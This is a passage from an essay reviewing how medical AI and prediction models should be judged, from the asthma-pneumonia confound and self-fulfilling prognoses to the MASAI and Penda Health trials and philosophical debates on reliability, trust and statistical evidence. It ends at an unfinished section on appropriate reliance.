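In the mid-1990s, researchers studied whether machine learning could help doctors decide which patients with pneumonia to admit to hospital. They wanted to estimate each patient's chance of dying so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. This would save money, and low-risk patients are safer away from hospitals.

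*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, reports that neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers also tried a less accurate method that produces readable rules. One of its rules was that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the rule that asthmatic patients were less likely to die was true of the records. Hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the average pneumonia patient. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and get help sooner.

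Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on the records correctly predicts that an asthmatic patient has a 5% risk of dying. If the hospital sends her home because of this prediction, her risk rises to 25%. To decide whether to admit her, the doctor needs both figures, but can estimate only the first from the records, because hardly any of the asthmatic patients in them stayed at home.

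The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dealt with it, for example by retraining the networks without any information about asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also have received such good care that a network would rate them as safe to send home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, because they could see the number responsible and change it.

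Caruana and colleagues conclude that hospitals should use models that people can read and edit. Using the records of 14,199 of the pneumonia patients, they trained a generalised additive model, one of the types that Rudin recommends, with a few extra terms for pairs of factors. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and an opaque method called random forests (0.846). The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. An expert could delete or redraw the model's term for any of these factors.

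London instead argues that each model should be used only for the task for which its developers validated it. He points out that the asthma rule is correct if the aim is to find the patients most likely to die under standard care. A hospital could therefore use such a model to look for patients who need more than standard care, but using it to decide whom to send home would be a mistake. He adds that every patient's outcome in the records depends partly on treatment, so asthma is only the most obvious case. This makes the model hard to repair by hand, since experts will correct only the patterns that strike them as odd.

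London and Caruana agree more than London's criticism suggests. Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, but says it needs repair before it is used for treatment decisions. They differ over how people would discover the problem. London's rule works only if somebody notices that predicting who will die is a different task from predicting who can safely go home. According to Caruana (2017), the researchers noticed because they could read the rule the model had learned. A trial of the new admissions policy would also have revealed the danger, but asthmatic patients in the trial might have died, whereas reading the model first protected them with little effort.

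The asthma pattern was real in the old records, so a model with that pattern removed would probably score slightly worse on them. A hospital that chose between the two versions by AUROC would then pick the dangerous one. London suggests that even a simple system would learn how dangerous untreated asthma is if it had fuller records of the care each patient received, but this would work only if some asthmatic patients in the records did not receive intensive care.

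### Predictions that come true because people act on them

If a hospital had used the pneumonia model to send asthmatic patients home, many of the patients it had rated low-risk would have died, and someone might have noticed the model was failing. The harm is harder to notice when acting on a prediction makes it come true.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital wants to stop giving it to patients who will not live long enough for it to be worthwhile. It builds a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will be alive in six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though their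 tumours are the ones that respond well to radiotherapy.

Some invented numbers show what happens next. Suppose the hospital has 500 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy does nothing for the slow-growing ones:

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate of survival to six months | 60% | 40% | |
| Alive at six months if everyone has radiotherapy | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 0.60 |
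| Alive at six months if only patients with slow-growing tumours have it | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 100 more deaths within six months, but the model's AUROC goes up. Its narrow accuracy rises too. If the hospital reads the model as predicting survival for everyone with a slow-growing tumour and death for everyone else, the model was right about 600 of the 1,000 patients before the policy and is right about 700 now. The doctors' own experience would also reassure them, because most of the patients they decided not to treat died soon afterwards.

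A calibration check would give the hospital a clue that something was wrong, because the model estimated that 40% of the patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20% did. But hospitals often respond to poor calibration by updating the model. If this hospital retrained its model on the new records, the estimate would fall to 20%, matching the observed survival rate, and withholding radiotherapy would look even more sensible.

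Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on past records, and is still well calibrated after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then using it has made no difference to how patients fare. Either each kind of patient gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment has changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. A model that helps patients should therefore become less well calibrated, because some of the bad outcomes it predicted will no longer happen.

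The proofs cover a simple case. The model uses one yes-or-no fact about each patient, the mix of patients stays the same, and a hospital that used to treat everybody or nobody now treats only patients whose estimate is above a threshold. In this case, using the model does harm if the hospital withdraws treatment from a group that the treatment was helping, or introduces it for a group that it hurts. The prediction is self-fulfilling if the model's AUROC stays the same or rises once the hospital starts using it. When the hospital reserves treatment for patients with a good outlook, as in the radiotherapy example, this always happens if the treatment doesn't lower either group's chance of survival.

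How accurate the model was beforehand appears in neither condition, so even excellent external validation offers no protection. A change in AUROC after deployment can be good or bad news, depending on what the hospital did before:

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Patients are worse off | Patients are better off |
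| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Patients are better off | Patients are worse off |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Patients are better off | Patients are worse off |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Patients are worse off | Patients are better off |

Preventing heart attacks is an example of the last kind. Doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to people a model rates as high-risk. If the drugs work, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the model seems to become less accurate. A hospital that dropped the model for this reason would be abandoning a tool that was saving lives.

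Van Amsterdam and colleagues do not identify a hospital where a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy has occurred, but such prophecies did occur in their simulations with treatment effects of ordinary size. Some real prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer follow the same reasoning as the radiotherapy policy. They are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Past neglect can also lead to harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. If doctors have treated one group of patients badly, an accurate model will predict poor results for that group, and a hospital short of ventilators might then give the ventilators to other patients.

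One remedy is to build a model that estimates how each patient would do with and without the treatment. Another is to judge deployment by patients' outcomes rather than predictive accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors get the model and then compare outcomes between the two groups of patients. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show more deaths among patients whose doctors had the model, however high its AUROC.

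### When the less accurate model is the better one

A model can be less useful than its accuracy suggests even when the treatment works and nobody misuses the predictions, because some mistakes are worse than others. The surgeons who operated at a 10% risk of ovarian cancer were in effect willing to perform up to nine unnecessary operations to treat one cancer. *Net benefit*, a measure that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, uses that exchange rate to combine the two kinds of result into one score. If *n* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk at which a doctor would treat, then:

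net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

When *t* is 10%, *t* / (1 − *t*) is one-ninth, so each false alarm cancels out a ninth of a correctly detected case. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and compare two invented models with the policy of calling everybody healthy:

| | Model A | Model B | Calling everybody healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 80 | 50 | 0 |
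| False alarms | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| All outputs that are right | 780 (78%) | 930 (93%) | 900 (90%) |
| Net benefit when *t* is 10% | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0 |

Model A is the better one to use, even though Model B is right far more often. Model A's score of 0.058 means that using it is worth as much as finding 58 ill patients in every 1,000 with no false alarms. Compared with Model B, it finds 30 more ill patients and raises 180 more false alarms, or six for each extra patient found. A doctor who would treat at a 10% risk would accept up to nine.

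Which model is better depends on which treatment doctors will give the people it flags. A doctor considering a more dangerous treatment might go ahead only if the risk is at least 20%. Each false alarm would then cancel out a quarter of a detected case, and Model B would score higher, at 0.045 to 0.030. The two models are equally good when the risk threshold *t* is one in seven, or about 14%.

Net benefit is a better guide to decisions than accuracy, but using it still means assuming that identifying an ill patient helps her. The problem with the pneumonia records can also affect it. If the model predicts death, flagging an asthmatic patient who survived because of intensive care would count as a false alarm, so the model would have a higher net benefit if it sent her home. Finding out whether using a model leaves patients better off requires a trial.

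### Trials of AI that detects disease

The largest trial of this kind in cancer screening is MASAI, the Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography that Ratti and Zuchowski described when only its early results were available. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and helped them spot cancers.

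The researchers wanted to know how many *interval cancers* each group would have, meaning cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years if there was no next round. They are a better measure than the number of cancers found, because some cancers that screening finds would never have harmed anyone. Finding and treating those is called overdiagnosis, and a system that did a lot of it would seem very sensitive. Goh, Goh and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, reviewed work published before these results and found that most evaluations had looked at the AI's performance rather than what happened to patients.

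Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. But the trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse, and 18% is within the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or relatively large (38 against 48).

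*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of trials of AI in diagnosis, reports more results from MASAI. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings than those in the control group, and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0.

Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so with AI it is 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next round. Some would have grown in the meantime, and the women who had them may well benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused any trouble. Finding either kind raises sensitivity by the same amount, so the rise alone does not show how many women benefit.

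An expert panel is more hopeful in its position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the panel thinks suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This inference from the type of cancer is reasonable, but as Sánchez points out, none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

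MASAI nevertheless gives a screening programme good grounds to adopt the system, whether or not the extra sensitivity saves lives. If AI-supported reading only matched the old method, it would still free nearly half of the radiologists' reading time, and the trial's results make it unlikely that many more cancers would be missed.

Trials in other fields have also tended to measure steps that come before the outcome patients care about. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 people having colonoscopies, in which AI helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the AI and in 40.4% without it. The gain was mainly in adenomas smaller than a centimetre, and the trial did not follow patients to see who developed cancer. In another trial, at four stroke centres, doctors began removing clots about 11 minutes sooner with software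 that detected blocked arteries on scans and alerted the team. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

Dismissing such evidence would be unreasonable. Doctors already know that removing a clot sooner is better for the brain, so saving 11 minutes probably does some good. The inference that patients benefit is strongest when earlier trials have shown that the treatment works and the AI finds patients like those in the trials. It is weaker for small adenomas, because the AI finds ones that doctors used to miss, and these are unlike most of those they used to treat.

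### Trials of language models in clinics

Some of the best evidence about language models comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. *Primary care in Kenya* (Korom and Kiptinness, 2022), written by two of Penda's staff, sets a demanding standard for any software that advises clinicians: the computer and the clinician together must produce a better outcome for the patient than the clinician alone. Korom and Kiptinness thought their clinics were ideal for meeting this standard because clinical officers see such a wide range of illnesses and have more room to improve than specialists in richer countries.

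Penda later built a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model. It checks the clinical officer's notes as she types them, but she makes all the decisions herself. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow mark means she may want to read its advice. If it finds something that could be dangerous, it shows a red warning that she has to read before going on.

Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool in 39,849 visits, about half of them with clinicians who had access to it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with the tool, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. But when Penda phoned patients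 afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

A randomised trial followed, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first in the world to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The researchers randomly gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care, or turned out to have an illness the officer had missed.

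Physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and again preferred the work of officers who had the tool. These officers had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, and the two groups were equally satisfied.

The raw failure rates make the tool look slightly worse than it probably was. The researchers assigned clinicians at random, but the two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The difference could still be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower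 to 8% higher. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

One explanation is that the tool improved care but the trial could not detect the benefit. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so even a large improvement in diagnosis may prevent few failures. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. Clinicians followed the advice completely for only about a fifth of the 1,000 red warnings that the researchers examined. Calculations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

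Two weeks may also be too short to reveal the harm from a missed diagnosis. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a Penda clinical officer who found a heart defect in an infant and says she would have missed it without the tool. A specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed medicine, and the child may need surgery. If the officer had missed the defect, the child might have seemed no worse two weeks later, in which case a trial like this one would have counted the visit as a success.

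The other explanation is that the ratings may have risen because the notes improved, rather than the care. The physicians judged the quality of care from notes, which AI Consult was designed partly to improve, and officers in the trial could copy its suggestions into them. If an officer takes the same history and prescribes the same medicine as before, but writes down more of her reasoning, a reviewer may give her a higher rating although nothing has changed for the patient. Some of the trial's other results fit this explanation. The researchers found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so the tool did affect at least some prescriptions.

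The trial can't show how much each explanation contributes. Agweyu and colleagues also suggest that Penda's clinics were already too good for the tool to make much difference, since they have regular audits and feedback. That is nearly the opposite of what Korom and Kiptinness had hoped in 2022. If Agweyu and colleagues are right, the same tool might make more of a difference in a clinic with lower standards.

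Penda could still reasonably keep using AI Consult. The language model costs about 4 cents per patient, so if the tool prevents five failures in every 1,000 patients, each prevented failure costs about $8, not counting the cost of building and running the rest of the tool. If it prevents none, Penda has lost very little, provided the tool does no harm. Reviewers judged about 4% of the red warnings they examined to be unsafe or inappropriate, but the researchers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions in the trial to the tool. They warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

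The same evidence would not justify a more expensive or more powerful system. If a hospital wanted to let a model prescribe without a clinician, the better-rated diagnoses would be weak evidence for doing so, because clinicians in the trial checked the advice and could reject it.

Trials large enough to settle such questions are slow, and the models change quickly. OpenAI had released stronger models than GPT-4o before the Penda trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the results came out almost a year later. A hospital group that waited for a trial of 100,000 patients would probably get results for a model that nobody still used. But the group could give each new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians first. It would then collect evidence about patient outcomes as part of an ordinary rollout, and several hospital groups that did this could combine their results.

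## Whether a good average justifies relying on a single output

A hospital group that tests a model with half its clinicians will learn how patients fare on average, but each clinician is responsible for the individual patient she is treating. Hanhart and Zohar think no amount of testing can solve this problem, because testing measures accuracy across a population. They claim that a pooled AUROC of 0.96 "entails nothing" about whether the system has classified a given patient correctly, and that better data would not change this.

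The obvious reply is that all medical evidence consists of averages. A trial shows how often a drug helped the people who took it, and a surgeon's record is an average too. If averages could never justify a decision about one patient, doctors could justify hardly any of their decisions.

Hanhart and Zohar's answer to a slightly different objection, that human experts are as opaque as algorithms, is also relevant here. If a radiologist can't explain why a nodule looks malignant, her colleagues can still question her, argue with her and hold her responsible, none of which they can do with a model. Her mistakes are also less systematic than a model's.

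Both differences matter because they affect what a doctor can learn about a particular case. A radiologist might admit, when questioned, that the image was blurred and she was half guessing. The doctor would then consider how often the radiologist is right when she is half guessing, which is still an average but a more useful one than her overall record.

### Choosing the right average

For the 58-year-old with diabetes whose retina IDx-DR cleared, the trainee wants to know what share of the people the system clears are free of the eye disease it screens for. AUROC doesn't provide this, because it measures how well a system ranks people. In the trial, where about 24% of participants had the eye disease, the published sensitivity and specificity imply a share of about 96%. In a clinic where only 10% have it, the share would be 98%. But this man has had diabetes for 15 years, and the eye disease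 becomes more common the longer people have diabetes. If 40% of patients like him have it, and the system works as well on them as on everyone else, the share falls to 91%.

The last figure is the best guide for him because it is based on the most information about him. So an average can justify some confidence about one patient, if the doctor uses the average for the right group.

Choosing that group can be difficult, and philosophers call this the reference class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the example of someone who smokes and exercises regularly. If 3% of smokers and 0.1% of regular exercisers have lung cancer, neither figure is right for a person who does both. The trainee's patient also has a photograph of borderline quality, so she would like to know how accurate IDx-DR is on poor photographs of people with long-standing diabetes. The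 trial may have included very few of them. If it included 30 and the system was right about them all, its true error rate for that group could still be nearly one in ten.

Hanhart and Zohar are therefore right that the published figures do not settle the matter. But to settle it, the trainee needs more specific statistical evidence of the same kind, or a better look at the eye.

Computational reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, so they also have to choose a group of cases. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, asks which cases should count. If every possible input counts, hardly any image-recognition system is reliable. In one experiment, a system recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of all possible positions wrong. It classified an overturned school bus as a snowplough and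 a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. Even so, it would be harsh to conclude that nobody could be justified in believing the system when it identifies an ordinary bus on the road.

Buijsman proposes judging the reliability of an output only by cases that resemble the actual one. The inputs should differ only slightly and in plausible ways, and the answers should be similar in content. If the system reports a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it reports a hammer and those in which there is one. Software that classified people's gender from photographs was right about 99% of the time for white men but only 65% for the group on which it did worst. On this proposal, a user could be justified in believing the software about a white man but not about someone else, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

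The range of similar cases can't be too narrow, either. A child who adds when he should multiply will get two times two right, but that doesn't make him reliable at multiplying twos. Buijsman gives no exact rule for how wide the range should be, and similarity is hard to judge from outside the network, because it may react very differently to two images that look the same to people. The proposal explains what would make a doctor's belief justified, but it is less useful for checking whether a particular belief is justified. It also leaves open whether worse errors should count more.

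### Errors that barely change the average

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, argued in a 2020 talk that some errors are so egregious that people should stop regarding a system as reliable, even if the errors are too rare to change its success rate noticeably. He called these "statistically insignificant but serious errors". Suppose a face-recognition program with an excellent record of identifying suspects picks out an innocent person. Its accuracy has hardly changed, but Humphreys thinks that its users no longer have good grounds to treat its outputs as knowledge. Durán sets out this argument to defend reliabilism against it.

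Durán's real example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight in 1996. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and the software tried to store a number for its horizontal velocity in a space too small to hold it. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, so this was a single failure across all the flights that used it.

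No sensible engineer would have launched another Ariane 5 with that software unchanged, and existing ideas about reliability are enough to explain why. The software's earlier successes were on a different rocket, and it failed on its only Ariane 5 flight.

A bizarre mistake can also reveal a defect that will cause others. One well-known network learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. Misclassifying one husky as a wolf lowers its accuracy score very slightly. But anyone who finds out why it happened will expect the same mistake with every husky in the snow, and should trust the network's earlier score less.

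Durán accepts that Humphreys has found a real problem but denies that one serious error must end our reliance on a system. He would first check whether the error was a random glitch, by running the program again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is probably systematic, and something was wrong with the evidence that the system was reliable. He distinguishes three possibilities:

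- **The evidence was good only for certain conditions.** A face-recognition program may work well until people start wearing surgical masks. Its users should suspend their reliance on it until the masks come off or somebody adapts the program.
- **The evidence was of the wrong kind.** His example is again Wu and Zhang's classifier of "criminal" faces, which had only a good score to support it. Its users should look for better evidence and revise their beliefs accordingly.
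- **Some evidence was missing.** NarxCare, which warns doctors about possible drug misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had allowed for pets. Here Durán relies on scientific and public debate, and on doctors checking critical outputs against the patient's history.

The first test is of limited use in medicine because many diagnostic networks always give the same answer to the same scan, so any mistake will recur, however unusual the case. A larger problem is that most of this advice applies after the mistake has been made. A doctor seeing a NarxCare warning for the first time could have used it only if somebody had already thought of pets.

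Durán could fairly reply that no theory of knowledge can guarantee that. He suspects that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory could provide. He describes an AI system that identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. The drug helped patients, but it can also make people more vulnerable to other viruses, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán would still treat the system as reliable, except for those patients. That seems reasonable, and it amounts to choosing a narrower group, as Buijsman recommends.

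Neither Humphreys nor Durán explains how to measure how serious an error is. Calling an innocent man guilty is worse than calling a husky a wolf because of what people may do to the man, though both claims are equally false. Seriousness therefore seems to matter more for deciding whether to act on an output than for deciding whether to believe it.

### Pritchard's parachute

Even a system that has made no serious errors may have come close to making many. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that coming this close is enough to make a system unfit for trust. He thinks trust is appropriate only if the outcome you want is *safe*, meaning that it could not easily fail to happen. For example, someone dangling from a penthouse balcony could easily fall, even if he never does, while someone watching television inside could not.

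Pritchard asks us to imagine a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that brings it close to failing on every jump. It is reliable in the sense that it will probably open, but it is not safe, because it could easily fail. He thinks nobody should trust it, and that skydivers carry a reserve parachute for this sort of reason.

He applies the same requirement to knowledge. If you buy a ticket in a national lottery, you can be almost certain from the odds that it lost, but the odds alone don't let you know that it did, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. You can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, because such papers take great care over lottery results and could not easily get them wrong.

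Pritchard applies this to generative AI, which produces text or images. These systems sometimes invent facts, and even sources, then withdraw the claims as soon as a user objects. He takes this as a sign that they are indifferent to truth. They are usually right because they imitate people who are usually right, but they can easily produce something false. He concludes that generative AI is reliable but untrustworthy, and that nobody can gain knowledge simply by trusting it, though people can still learn from it if they check its output. The argument would cover MAI-DxO and Penda's AI Consult, which use language models, but not EchoNext.

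A rational person probably doesn't need safety in addition to good odds. Suppose you have to jump with one of two parachutes. Pritchard's opens 99% of the time, but always only barely. The other comes from a factory that mistakenly sews 2% of its parachutes shut, while the rest open perfectly. A good one could not easily fail, but you can't tell whether yours is good, and you are twice as likely to die with the factory's parachute as with Pritchard's. Krauss (2020) asks why anyone at risk would prefer Pritchard's notion of risk to the ordinary one, and it is hard to think of a reason.

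The original parachute is frightening partly because a 1% chance of death is very high. A reserve that also fails 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, cuts the risk to 1 in 10,000, which is reason enough to carry one. Near failures also suggest that the risk may soon rise. A parachute that only just opens may not open for a heavier jumper or on a wet day. This is a good reason to study a medical system's near misses, but they matter here because they change how likely the doctor should think a failure is.

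The lottery can be explained in a similar way. Pritchard is right that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket merely because it was unlikely to win, but the ticket's only value was a small chance of a large prize, and checking the result would have taken almost no effort. The philosopher Yang argues more generally that accounts of luck in terms of what could easily have happened reduce to probability.

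Pritchard also gives no error rates for generative AI, and it is unclear whether they would matter to his argument. A lottery ticket may have a one in ten million chance of winning, and he still says you could easily be wrong to believe it will lose. By that standard, a chatbot that invented one drug dose in ten million might be untrustworthy too, but a hospital would be foolish to reject it in favor of a source that was wrong more often. If a low enough error rate would make a chatbot safe, he needs to show that current rates are too high for the task.

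For some tasks, a good average clearly does justify relying on a single output. In Microsoft's simulation, MAI-DxO was wrong about nearly one case in five, so it could easily be wrong about the next, but the physicians were wrong far more often. A patient who trusted only sources that could not easily be wrong would have to distrust both, and she would still need a diagnosis. Pritchard's advice to check an output against independent evidence is good when checking is possible. When it isn't, the patient has to compare how likely each source is to be right.

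### Statistical evidence in court

People seem to want more than good odds before a court convicts someone. In a well-known thought experiment, 100 prisoners are in a yard when 99 of them kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. If prosecutors charge one prisoner at random, the probability that he is guilty is 99%. Most people think a court should not convict him, although courts often convict on eyewitness testimony, which may well be less than 99% reliable.

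The reluctance is hard to justify by counting the costs of mistakes. If *p* is the probability of guilt, convicting does less expected harm than acquitting when:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of convicting an innocent person / cost of acquitting a guilty one

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict when *p* is above 90%. The prisoner's case easily meets that threshold. Littlejohn, in *Truth, Knowledge, and the Standard of Proof in Criminal Law*, calls this kind of argument powerful but still thinks it would be wrong to convict.

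Ross's *Recent work on the proof paradox* surveys the explanations philosophers have offered. One is that the evidence does not depend on what this prisoner did, since it would be the same if he were the innocent one. Another is Pritchard's, that the court could too easily be wrong. Martin Smith, who also wrote *Against Legal Probabilism*, thinks a court needs evidence whose failure would call for an explanation. If an eyewitness names the wrong man, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie, but none is needed if the prisoner in the dock happens to be the innocent one. Others say that the court does not know he is guilty, or that it has not ruled out a possibility it can't properly ignore.

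Other explanations are moral and practical. The same evidence applies to all 100 prisoners, so a court that consistently convicted on it would be certain to punish an innocent man. A prisoner who expects to be convicted on the numbers whatever he does also has less reason to stay out of the fight.

None of these accounts is generally accepted. Ross points out that if a court must have evidence that could not easily mislead it, a mistaken verdict may never be acceptable, even when several honest and convincing witnesses all happened to be wrong. Smith's account seems to rule out convictions based only on a DNA match, because unrelated people occasionally match by chance. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* finds three of the leading accounts inadequate, including Pritchard's, and recommends paying more attention to values. Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, argues that worrying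 about knowledge distorts how criminal courts use statistics.

Courts are inconsistent about whether statistical evidence alone is enough. Some American appeal courts have accepted a DNA match alone as sufficient for a conviction. British courts have held employers liable for asbestos-related disease on the basis of statistics about risk, because victims could rarely prove which employer's asbestos had made them ill.

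The first explanation, about whether the evidence depends on the facts of the case, helps distinguish between uses of AI. EchoNext's flag depends on the patient's heart. If his heart were healthy, the system would probably not have flagged his ECG. Loomis's COMPAS score is more like the evidence against the prisoner. It was based on Loomis's record and questionnaire answers, and would have been the same whether or not he was going to reoffend. In *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, Steele and Colyvan say the troubling legal cases rest almost entirely on a probability from a single statistical model. A sentence based on COMPAS alone would fit that description, which supports the Wisconsin court's demand for independent reasons.

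Many forecasts in medicine are also based on a patient's record, and doctors have less reason to avoid them. A doctor who tells a patient that he will probably have a heart attack is not blaming him. She can also respond to that uncertainty, for instance by ordering another test, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit.

### Weighing errors by their cost

A doctor who is content with probabilities still needs to know how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose System A makes a mistake in 1% of cases, and each mistake does 100 units of harm. System B makes a mistake in 3% of cases, and each does 5 units. The expected harm per case is:

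- System A: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0
- System B: 0.03 × 5 = 0.15

A hospital that chose the more accurate system would do nearly seven times as much harm. Net benefit partly accounts for this by weighing missed cases against false alarms, but it treats all missed cases alike, even though a system that misses ten slow-growing cancers is better than one that misses ten aggressive ones.

Weighting errors by their harm also addresses much of what worried Humphreys. Suppose System B also makes another kind of mistake once in every 10,000 cases, and each one causes 10,000 units of harm. Its accuracy falls only from 97% to 96.99%, but its expected harm rises from 0.15 to 1.15 per case, and System A becomes the better choice. The hospital can reach that conclusion without deciding whether System B still counts as reliable.

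However, the calculation depends on accurate inputs, and the rate of the worst mistakes is usually the hardest to measure. If the hospital tested System B on 3,000 patients, there would be about a 74% chance that the catastrophic mistake never appeared. The hospital would then choose System B, and the figures would seem to support that choice. It can protect itself to some extent by working out in advance which mistakes would be catastrophic and having a doctor check the outputs where they could occur.

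An average also doesn't show who is harmed, even after weighting. If the original System B makes all its mistakes on one-tenth of the patients, it is wrong about 30% of them, and their expected harm is 1.5 per case. If System A's mistakes are spread evenly, those patients would be better off with System A, although System B does far less harm overall. A hospital that knows who they are can use System A for them and System B for everyone else. If it doesn't know, it may reasonably use System B for everyone, but it should keep looking for the patients who are worse off with it.

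Somebody also has to decide what counts as 100 units of harm, and patients will disagree. Once that is settled and there are figures for the right group of patients, the case for acting on an accurate system's output is much stronger than when all errors counted equally. The doctor and her patient can weigh the same risks, and the patient can refuse.

The case for relying on a single output is weaker in court. In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue that in some high-stakes areas a system's reliability does not provide the moral justification that people need. Weighting errors by how bad they are may not provide it either, as the example of the prisoners in the yard shows. A court could avoid convicting the defendant by treating a wrongful conviction as 100 times worse than a wrongful acquittal. But if there had been 1,000 prisoners and 999 attackers,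 the court would have to convict him under the same rule. Anyone who still objects must object to something other than the chance of a mistake and how bad it would be.

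## How clinicians and other users respond to accurate systems

The clinical officers in the Nairobi trial fully followed only a minority of AI Consult's red warnings, although few of the warnings were bad. They probably ignored some good advice, but following every warning would have meant accepting the bad advice too. Researchers call the ideal *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance.

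### Measuring appropriate reliance

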